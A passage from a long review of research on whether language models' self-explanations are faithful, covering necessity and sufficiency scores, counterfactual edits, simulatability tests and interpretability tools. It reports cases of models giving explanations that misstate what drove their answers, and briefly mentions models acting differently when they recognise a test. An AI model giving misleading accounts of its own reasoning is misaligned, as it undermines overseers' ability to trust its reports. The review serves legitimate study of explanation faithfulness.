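| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beat a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations measure whether the factors that a model listed first also scored highest. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random orders average 0. With three factors and no ties, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and the results for advisors are somewhat lower than that. These results are averages, and individual models differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.014 for necessity on the prompts, hardly better than chance, and Gemini scored 0.755 for sufficiency.

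However, no model could have done well on both criteria for the advisors. The instructions required a single ranking based on both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency). For the three factors that a model named, the order by necessity and the order by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so a ranking that matched one perfectly would usually have matched the other poorly.

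The 57.6% is less damning than it sounds because it compares the weakest of three named facts with the strongest of fifteen unnamed ones. If a model picked three of the 18 facts at random, and no two had the same score, it would leave out a fact that scored higher than one of its picks in 815 cases out of 816. Ties make this less likely in practice, since three trials allow very few different scores. The models evidently do better than chance at identifying which facts influence them. The lower figures for the prompts aren't comparable, because a model that names all the risky passages in a three-passage prompt has nothing left to omit.

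Pawar and colleagues also compared the first two factors that models named for the advisors with the two highest-scoring factors that they didn't name. The named pair had an average necessity of 0.640, against 0.617 for the unnamed pair. The unnamed pair scored slightly higher on sufficiency, at 0.345 against 0.323. The comparison favours the unnamed factors because the researchers chose them after seeing the scores. Still, it suggests that several facts about a client often matter about equally, in which case any list of three will leave out something just as important.

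More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors, but it didn't consistently help the model rank them. GPT-5.4 omitted a more sufficient factor in 76% of advisor answers without reasoning and in 40% at the highest setting. The correlation between its ranking and necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.353.

One result for the prompts looks like a preference for plausible explanations. Some prompts contained an attempt to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules. When this factor was present, the models named it more often than they named any other factor when that one was present, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the risk scores. A jailbreak attempt is an obvious thing for a safety reviewer to mention, whether or not it made much difference to the score.

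### What to put in a factor's place

To find out whether a client's age mattered, an experimenter has to replace it with something. For the advisors, Pawar and colleagues mainly used the most different valid value, so that an age near one end of the scale became an age near the other. They also tried "[UNKNOWN]". For two Claude models, the average necessity of the three named factors was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 with opposite values, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 with "[UNKNOWN]". The factors rank in the same order, but one with a necessity of 0.5 under one replacement might have 0.6 under another.

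A third version made the smallest available change, which for the prompts meant replacing a risky passage with another from the same category. The necessity of the first-named factor was 0.706 when the replacement came from a contrasting category and 0.311 when it came from the same one. With same-category replacements, the second and third factors scored 0.331 and 0.307, so necessity was about the same whatever the factor's rank.

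This last result is a problem for the main scores. Replacing profanity with different profanity keeps the factor "profanity" in the prompt, yet the risk score changed about 30% of the time. Some passages may be worse than others in the same category, and some of the changes may just be sensitivity to wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that faithfulness tests rarely measure such effects separately. The formula for PN doesn't subtract them either. Reporting the difference between the two kinds of replacement, about 0.4 for the first-named factor, would better show how much the category itself mattered.

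Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that blanking out features makes scores hard to interpret, because the resulting inputs are unlike those a model normally receives. The sufficiency test for advisors is an extreme case because it blanks out 17 of the 18 facts about a client. The model might then recommend whichever advisor seems safest for an unknown client. If that is also the advisor it originally recommended, almost any factor will look sufficient.

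### Sufficient for which inputs?

Watson and colleagues calculate sufficiency relative to a context, and *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) does much the same with a definition from earlier work by Dasgupta and colleagues. If f is the model, x is the input, e is the explanation and μ is a probability distribution over possible inputs, the sufficiency of e is

Pr( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from μ among the inputs to which e applies.

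The bank's program approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone who has both a sufficient income and a clean record. Suppose it approves a loan and gives the applicant's income as the reason. If every combination of the three factors is equally common, three quarters of applicants with a sufficient income get the loan, so the explanation has a sufficiency of 0.75. If only people with clean records ever apply, its sufficiency is 1, even though the program and the explanation are the same.

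*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves a general version of this for explanations of any form, including free text. If the model's output varies across the inputs that an explanation fits, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. The theorem doesn't apply to "Because of the guarantor", since the program approves everyone who has a guarantor. Few explanations of a language model's answers are likely to fit only inputs that produce the same output, so a sufficiency score means little until the grader specifies the distribution of inputs.

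A grader can vary the fields in a list of 18, but it is much less clear which other inputs a paragraph of prose is supposed to cover. Nguyen and colleagues let the model decide, in a procedure they call self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff). The model first answers a question and explains its answer. Given the explanation, it then writes other inputs that could have led to it, and answers the original task for each new input. The researchers use a measure from information theory to compare these answers with the original one. If the explanation contains everything that mattered, the answers should agree.

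Unlike a test with a known cue, such as a suggested answer planted in the question, the procedure uses the actual text of the explanation and does not require anyone to guess in advance what might have influenced the model. Where both kinds of test apply, their results agree. The procedure is lenient because the standard is the model's own classification of which inputs fit its explanation.

Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger and more accurate models did little better. An earlier version of the paper's abstract, under the title *Sufficiency is Relative*, described the scores as uncorrelated with size and accuracy, while the later version describes them as weakly correlated. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model contains some information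 about whether an explanation is sufficient.

A low SCSuff score is more informative than a high one, because the test can catch an explanation that leaves too much open but doesn't require the explanation to be specific about causes. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis by writing that the patient's record points clearly to respiratory failure. If it then has to invent records that fit this explanation, it will probably invent clear cases of respiratory failure and give them all the same diagnosis. The explanation would score well, but the reader wouldn't learn which entries in the record mattered.

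### The smallest change that flips the answer

A sufficient explanation may also contain unnecessary parts. If having a guarantor is enough to ensure approval, "The applicant had a guarantor and large feet" is a sufficient explanation, but the large feet are unnecessary. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) defines a minimal sufficient reason as the smallest set of input features that, if held fixed, guarantees the same prediction. This definition excludes unnecessary parts of the input rather than of the explanation's text. Finding the smallest set is hard because even 18 features have 262,143 non-empty subsets, and the guarantee has to cover every value of the features left out.

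Explanations that describe a change must meet a similar requirement. An applicant with a guarantor, a good income and a clean record might be told, "We would have refused you if you had had no guarantor and had defaulted before." Both changes are needed, since undoing either one restores the approval. Adding "and if you had earned less" would still describe a refusal, but the extra change would be unnecessary. Minimal changes also handle overdetermination better than PN does, because the smallest change that flips this decision involves the guarantor and one of the other two factors.

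Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could describe such changes to their own decisions. They used small tasks with two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They asked each model about every possible combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked it to alter an input so that it would have given the opposite answer. A proposed change is valid if the model really does give the opposite answer in a fresh conversation. For valid changes, the excess distance is

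ED = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x′ is the model's proposal, x* is the nearest input that flips the answer, and d is a distance between 0 and 1.

Without further instructions, models almost always proposed changes that were valid but far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3's changes were valid every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is valid, but it doesn't help locate the point at which o3's price crosses $1.5 million.

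When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models overcorrected. Most of the changes they proposed on the income task were too small to flip the answer, so average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of proposals were exactly minimal. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, since 91.4% of one Llama model's invalid proposals on the income task were invalid under all 50 wordings tested.

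Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had ten Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative and judge whether one sentence followed from another. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own prediction would flip. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate and an increase of 12 percentage points in flip rate per doubling in size. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

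The flip rate in the later study is the same thing as validity in the earlier one, but the two studies don't measure minimality alike. Both define the ideal change as the nearest input that flips the answer. Mayne and colleagues could find that input and measure how far the model overshot it. Nobody can search every possible film review, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how similar the edited text was to the original:

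closeness = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

They say this doesn't show that a text is minimal among all possible texts. If a model changes 50 words in a 1,000-word review, the closeness is about 0.95, whether the flip required 50 changes or one. An unchanged text scores 1. So the high closeness scores don't contradict the earlier finding that models overshoot.

The studies may also disagree about the effect of model size because the smallest models in the later study were much smaller than any in the earlier one and may have had trouble editing text at all. Film reviews are also an easy case, because replacing "terrible" with "great" will change almost any competent reader's verdict. A model could do this well using general knowledge of what a positive review looks like, without any knowledge specific to itself. Such general knowledge would help much less in finding the age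 at which the model's prediction of somebody's income would change. It would help to test whether a model's own edits flip its predictions more reliably than another model's edits do.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the most important evidence before editing it. The edits were closer to the original texts and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but they flipped the predictions less often. With this extra step, the explanations looked better on two measures but predicted the models' behavior less well.

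### How short an explanation can be

Shortening an explanation is another way to reduce its idle parts, and brevity is easier to measure. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, asked seven models to explain their answers to 2,590 school science questions, then to rewrite each explanation with a word limit 10% to 90% lower. An explanation's sufficiency score was the probability that a small Qwen model assigned to the correct answer after reading the question and the explanation, with any mention of the answer masked.

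Moderately shortening the explanations often did little harm, but scores fell as the length limits tightened. At a tenth of the original length, accuracy stayed above 84% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini but fell below 75% for two other models. Scores fell more steeply when the researchers repeated the experiment in Persian.

How much the full explanations helped is less clear. In English, the small model gave the correct answer an average probability of 80.7% with no explanation and between 81.8% and 87.3% with one. In Persian, explanations from two of the seven models scored below the baseline of 72.8%. That baseline is suspicious because the small model got only 47.9% of the Persian questions right without help. If it always chose the option it considered most probable, the correct answer could have a probability of at most 1/2 whenever it was wrong, so the average couldn't exceed 0.479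 + 0.521 × 0.5, or about 74%. To average 72.8%, the model would have to be nearly certain on every question it got right and almost evenly split between two options on every question it got wrong. The 72.8% and 47.9% figures probably come from different procedures.

This sufficiency score measures whether an explanation leads another model to the correct answer, not whether the factors it names determine the answer of the model that wrote it. If a model answers wrongly and accurately reports why, its explanation may well get a low score. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak therefore show that many explanations contain words a reader doesn't need, but those words may accurately describe something that influenced the model.

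### Factors that aren't on the list

Experimenters can only test the factors they think of. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B that no ordinary list of factors would have covered. The code in question included a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down and added the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made such a mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, although they don't affect what the code does.

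Karvonen and colleagues found this by having another AI model propose causes and test each one by editing the prompt, typically in 5 to 15 experiments. This search is much wider than changing 18 fields, but it can still miss causes, so they treat the measured effects of the edits as facts, but not the explanations that the investigating model bases on them.

When an explanation is in free prose, a grader must also decide which factors it names. Pawar and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the names. When they let models use their own words and asked the same question again, the advisors changed the text in about 93% of the positions on their lists of three, compared with 24% when the names were fixed. Much of this change must have been paraphrase, but a grader would have to work out how much.

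Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, rewrite the question with one concept changed, and judge which concepts each explanation names as an influence on the answer. They then calculate the correlation between a concept's effect on the answers and how often the explanations name it as an influence. The second model also makes mistakes. When Luo and colleagues used this method on questions about two people, the model often mixed up the two until the researchers renamed them Person 1 and Person 2.

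Luo and colleagues also use the method to change the model's answer instead of grading its explanation. They delete from the question every concept that the explanation doesn't credit and ask the model again, so that an unmentioned factor such as gender can't influence the new answer. On questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It didn't reduce the number for a smaller Qwen model, which credited different concepts each time.

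All of these methods have trouble with factors that depend on each other. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one may change what the remaining text means. For example, if a job candidate has thirty years of experience, changing her age to 26 would make her application contradictory unless her experience changed too.

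Scoring factors separately can even give a true explanation a score of zero. Suppose the bank's program approves the applicant, and its explanation is that the applicant's income and clean record were enough together, which is true. Both factors still have a PN of 0, because the applicant also has a guarantor. If the program treats missing information as a reason to refuse, neither factor is enough by itself, so both also have a PS of 0. To confirm the explanation, the grader has to keep both factors and remove everything else, but the separate scores give no reason to test that pair.

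## Tests of what an explanation predicts

The bank program's explanation that the applicant's income and clean record were together enough for approval was true, but it scored zero on tests that change one factor at a time. However, the explanation predicts that the program would approve the same applicant without the guarantor. That prediction is correct, and if it were wrong, the explanation would be false.

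In a prediction test, an observer, either a person or another language model, reads an explanation and predicts what the model will do in a case whose result the observer hasn't seen. The explanation earns credit if it improves the prediction, a quality researchers call simulatability. This is a practical form of Popper's demand that a theory rule something out. It tests the explanation as a whole, so nobody has to decide in advance which factors to test together.

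### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest test, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation is meant to explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that the observer can succeed without learning anything from the explanation, since the question may be easy to guess or the explanation may give away the answer. In one of their examples, a model has to choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which makes it obvious that the model chose exhaustion.

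To correct for guessing, Hase and colleagues subtract the observer's success without the explanation. If x is the question, y is the model's answer and e is the explanation, then

gain = 1[y | x, e] − 1[y | x]

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts y correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. To correct for leakage, they check whether the observer can predict y from the explanation without seeing the question. They then sort the explanations into a leaking group and a non-leaking group and average the two results:

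LAS = ½ (mean gain in the leaking group + mean gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 10 don't help. The average gain is 27 points, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is 15.

The adjustment gives a lot of weight to explanations that don't leak the answer, which may be a very small group. Using a small language model as the observer, Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. In the second dataset, the roughly 30 in every 1,000 explanations that didn't leak would determine half of the score. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault, which is reasonable because it is hard to explain an answer without hinting at it.

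### Predicting a different answer

Testing an explanation on a different question avoids most of the leakage. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

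Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation, and kept those for which the explanation implied an answer. They then calculated two scores:

precision = share of these questions to which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

"Humans do not consume meat" implies answers to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it has higher generality. An explanation can be general and still commit the model to an answer in each case, as "all birds can fly" does. "I weighed all the relevant considerations" doesn't imply an answer to any other question, so neither score is defined for it. A grader should count such an explanation as a failure rather than leave it out of the average, because otherwise a model could avoid bad scores by being vague.

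It isn't always clear what an explanation implies. One model's explanation of why monkeys don't outlive humans gave the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer, using common sense to fill in missing facts. The annotators still agreed only moderately on general-knowledge questions, and less on a task about which of two replies people would prefer. Agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators was about as high as agreement among the annotators.

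GPT-4's explanations didn't predict its answers especially well. It said a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork, but when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for the two models tested, and chains of thought weren't much better than explanations written after the answer. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so people's preferences didn't indicate which explanations would predict the model's behaviour.

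To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect explanations that are this bad. But a precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might predict the model's answers nearly as well without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) addresses this by having the predictor answer before and after seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses the same design with human readers and LLM judges.

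### How much explanations add

The results are more favourable in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measure the gain from an explanation as a share of the largest gain possible, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made the predictions perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. For the model Qwen 3 32B, for example, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This is a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so the NSG is about 0.36.

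Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave soon. The second question in each pair usually came from a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. This avoids some of the incoherent counterfactuals that language models invent. Five language models made the predictions.

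Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was higher for predicting diabetes (42.8%) than for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0%). On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, which means the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

Some of the gain may not be due to faithfulness. Without an explanation, the predictors much too often expected the model to change its answer. In cases where the model gave the same answer again, the predictor gpt-oss-20b expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation, compared with 18.2% when it had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. That is reasonable, but any text that made the first answer seem well supported might have encouraged predictors to expect it again.

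Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. NSG was only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across families, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model that gave the answer.

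The remaining few points seem to reflect real differences between models. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the example was changed to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

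According to Mayne and colleagues, this advantage suggests that models have information about themselves that an outside observer can't get. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the replacement explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and hadn't seen how the first model behaved in other cases. An outsider who had studied the first model might have explained it just as well.

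Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which was true of 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. This explanation was clearly misleading, but some of the others may have been for cases that were hard to predict, since the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation.

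### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

Predicting decisions about tidy records is easier than explaining why a model did something odd in the middle of a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues built a system for the harder problem, called CHIVE, which is how they discovered that parameter names had misled Gemma about the range of a function. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
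2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Because a language model writes the explanations, Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, even if they pass the last step. They therefore test predictors only on the measured effects of the edits. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between. The false claims are hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing, so they aren't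 easy to dismiss.

One investigation shows how testing a prediction can refute a model's self-explanation. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With the original prompt, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its chain of thought it cited the show's popularity as the reason. If that were the main cause, the order of the list shouldn't matter much. But the model picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

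Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test three interpretability tools that read a model's internal activity. Activation oracles answer questions about the activity, natural-language autoencoders describe it in words, and sparse autoencoders list its active features. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true, with or without one of the tools. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

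None of the tools helped. With Gemma as the target model, Opus scored 0.814 with only the transcript and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The result was the same with a second target model and with more tool calls.

The main problem seems to be that the tools report what is active in the model but rarely what causes what. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the causal connection in only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel, because it had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and since xqc is one, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default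 would make no difference.

These tools may still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change the model's internal activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and someone with access to the model could edit the prompt instead of using the tools. The tools are more valuable where nobody can design a clean edit to the prompt, such as when a model may have acted differently because it recognised the prompt as a possible test. But in an accompanying article, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. That seems right, because the tools didn't help where researchers could check them.

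### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably on new investigations, and their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations.

The improvement also carried over to tests the models hadn't trained on, in which researchers plant a hint in the question and ask whether removing it would change the answer. Earlier training methods had done less well outside the setting they were designed for. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), whose method gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

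The trained models were still far from reliable. In one test, users described a dispute, gave their own opinion and asked who was in the wrong. When the opinion had changed the larger model's verdict, the trained model detected this only 11% of the time. The smaller one detected it 82% of the time and gave false alarms in 9% of the other cases.

This training also allowed a better test of privileged access. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour that they had used to train Qwen itself. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The result is compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because the outsiders in their experiment had no such data to learn from. (The question isn't settled, since another group did find privileged access with the same two models in a test with planted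 hints.)

Training the models to write explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The larger model's accuracy at mentioning a hint when it had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with only the conversation. The explanations confidently described specific edits and their supposed effects, but were often wrong. Specific explanations are easier to test, but they can also do more harm if readers believe them before they are tested.

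### Swapping explanations between cases

If an explanation helps with prediction, it may be because of what is particular to this case or because of something that would apply to any case. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, separate these with a swap. They study explanations of the world rather than self-explanations. A language model explains why a planned change to a machine-learning system should help or hurt, and a forecaster, also a language model, predicts the result. The forecaster sees a description of the experiment either alone, with the explanation written for it (the matched explanation), or with a donor explanation written for another experiment. If R is the average forecasting error, then

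gain over description = R(description) − R(matched)

gain over donor = R(donor) − R(matched)

Both gains must be positive. If an explanation beats the description but not the donor, it helped for some reason other than its fit to this experiment.

Ning and colleagues ran three studies with 336 planned experiments in total and recorded all forecasts before looking at the results. One study used artificial tasks, another used predictions of how molecules behave in 12 laboratory tests from the Tox21 collection, and the third used 24 datasets from the OpenML repository. The errors below are in different units, so they are comparable only within a row.

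| Study | Source of the donor explanation | Description only | Matched | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tasks | A different change | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Tox21 | Same change, different random seed | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML | Same change, different random seed | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |

The matched explanations clearly beat the donors only on the artificial tasks, where the gain was 0.051 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.108). Even there, the gain over the description could have been due to chance, and the forecasters' uncertainty ranges scored worse with the explanations than without them. By the rules Ning and colleagues set in advance, this study was inconclusive and the other two didn't confirm what they were testing for.

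The choice of donor makes the Tox21 and OpenML results hard to interpret. The donor experiments there used the same data and the same change as the originals, but a different random seed. The change had an effect in the same direction in both experiments in 27 of 36 Tox21 pairs and 54 of 72 OpenML pairs. A good explanation of one experiment could easily be a good explanation of the other, so if it fails to beat the donor, that doesn't show it was generic. A better donor would be similar enough to be believable but come from an experiment with a different result.

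However, some explanations for twins contradicted each other. In one Tox21 pair, the planned change was to describe a larger neighbourhood around each atom. One twin's explanation predicted that performance would fall by 0.010 because different structures would be confused with each other. The other twin's explanation predicted a rise of 0.012 because the system would capture more of the molecules' ring structures. Performance fell in both, by 0.020 and 0.010. The model could evidently produce a plausible mechanism for either a rise or a fall.

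### Filling in the fields

Asking models for testable explanations might produce better ones. Ning and colleagues designed a card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, something measurable that should change along the way, the conditions under which the proposed change should help, a result that would prove the explanation wrong, and a prediction for a modified experiment. When models proposed changes to the artificial tasks in the ordinary way, none of 60 explanations contained all six, but 59 of 60 did when the prompt asked for the card.

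The predictions were no more accurate with the card. The predicted direction was right in 31 of 52 cases (59.6%) without it and 34 of 59 (57.6%) with it. The models predicted an improvement in 109 of these 111 cases, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 57.7% of the time. They also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, but only 33 of 59 (55.9%) did. The cards still help graders, who can check claims the models would otherwise have left out. But when a model fills in the field for what would prove its explanation wrong, that isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

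The Tox21 cards made the forecaster more consistent, which someone could easily mistake for an improvement. They reduced the average difference between two forecasts of the same result by 64.5%, and donor cards reduced it by 59.1%, but neither kind of card changed the error much. When a second forecaster used the same cards, its forecasts also became more consistent, but its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. The cards seem to have supplied a number that the forecasts converged on, whether or not it was accurate.

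In the OpenML study, the cards' contents often did not reach the forecaster, because another model had to extract the fields from written notes and 78 of 144 cards came out empty. Ning and colleagues later gave a forecaster the full notes instead, but still found no detectable gain in accuracy.

To test whether these forecasters could have used a good explanation if they had received one, Ning and colleagues wrote explanations themselves for 40 artificial tasks in which the planned change was to add squared terms to the data. The change helps if the underlying relationship is curved but not if it is straight, and the task description left out which it was. The forecaster's average error was 6.4 percentage points with only the description, 3.8 with a true note about the relationship and 8.2 with a false one. So the forecaster did use a mechanism when it had one. But the note was a very strong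 clue, and the experiment can't show whether the forecaster would have noticed a subtler one.

### Who predicts, and what

All of these scores depend on the predictor as well as the explanation. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. These figures give an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini, so normalizing the gain reduces the relative difference but doesn't remove it. The predictors agreed better on which models had the more useful explanations, so rankings are more trustworthy than scores.

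A predictor may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how simpler programs would classify texts, such as identifying a person's profession from a short biography. The programs had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task description and the category names scored above 70%. They must have matched at least 40% of the programs' mistakes without any information about how the programs worked.

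Adding explanations then changed little, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words about scholarship and professors, and another associated it with "D.D.S." and "teeth", yet both methods scored 0.712 on average.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" can force predictors to use the explanations. But when Poché and colleagues did this, the highest-scoring explanation simply revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This is the leakage problem again, because the explanation contained nothing about how the program made its decisions. Instructions to the predictor may not help either. Hase and Potts sensibly warn their predictors that assuming the model answers correctly won't work, but when Poché and colleagues told predictors to imitate the program, the predictors' scores generally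 fell. Poché and colleagues also make some more promising suggestions, which are to include more of the program's mistakes, to use several predictors, and to check that an explanation beats one that only leaks the answer.

The choice of questions matters just as much. If the new question is too far from the original, the observer needs to know things about the model that no reasonable explanation would include. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. This doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. In their tests, the NSG fell as they allowed records to differ in more features. When the questions are very similar, the model's answer will rarely change, so the observer can do well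 by always predicting the same answer.

Even well-chosen questions can't distinguish explanations that imply the same answers. If Claude adds small numbers correctly, the explanation that it carries the 1 predicts every sum Claude will give, so that explanation has 100% precision even though it is false. Its NSG wouldn't be high, because an observer who knows arithmetic can predict the sums without an explanation, but the true explanation, that Claude uses two parallel routes, would score no higher.

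## Scoring by rubrics, language-model judges and human readers

Prediction tests require new questions and access to the model that answers them. Having someone read an explanation and score it takes much less work, and when there are thousands of explanations, the reader is usually another language model.

An LLM judge works from a prompt that states a criterion and includes the text to grade. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give their judges a question, the correct answer, a model's full chain of thought and one step from it. The judge rates how much this step changed the chance that the model would reach its final answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is told that most steps deserve a score near 0. It reasons in writing, then puts the score in a marked place for a program to read.

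The judge doesn't run the model it is grading, so its score is an estimate based on reading the explanation. It would also return a number if prompted to rate how hard the explanation is to vary, but such a score is informative only if that quality is visible in the text and the judge can detect it.

### Philosophical criteria as features of a text

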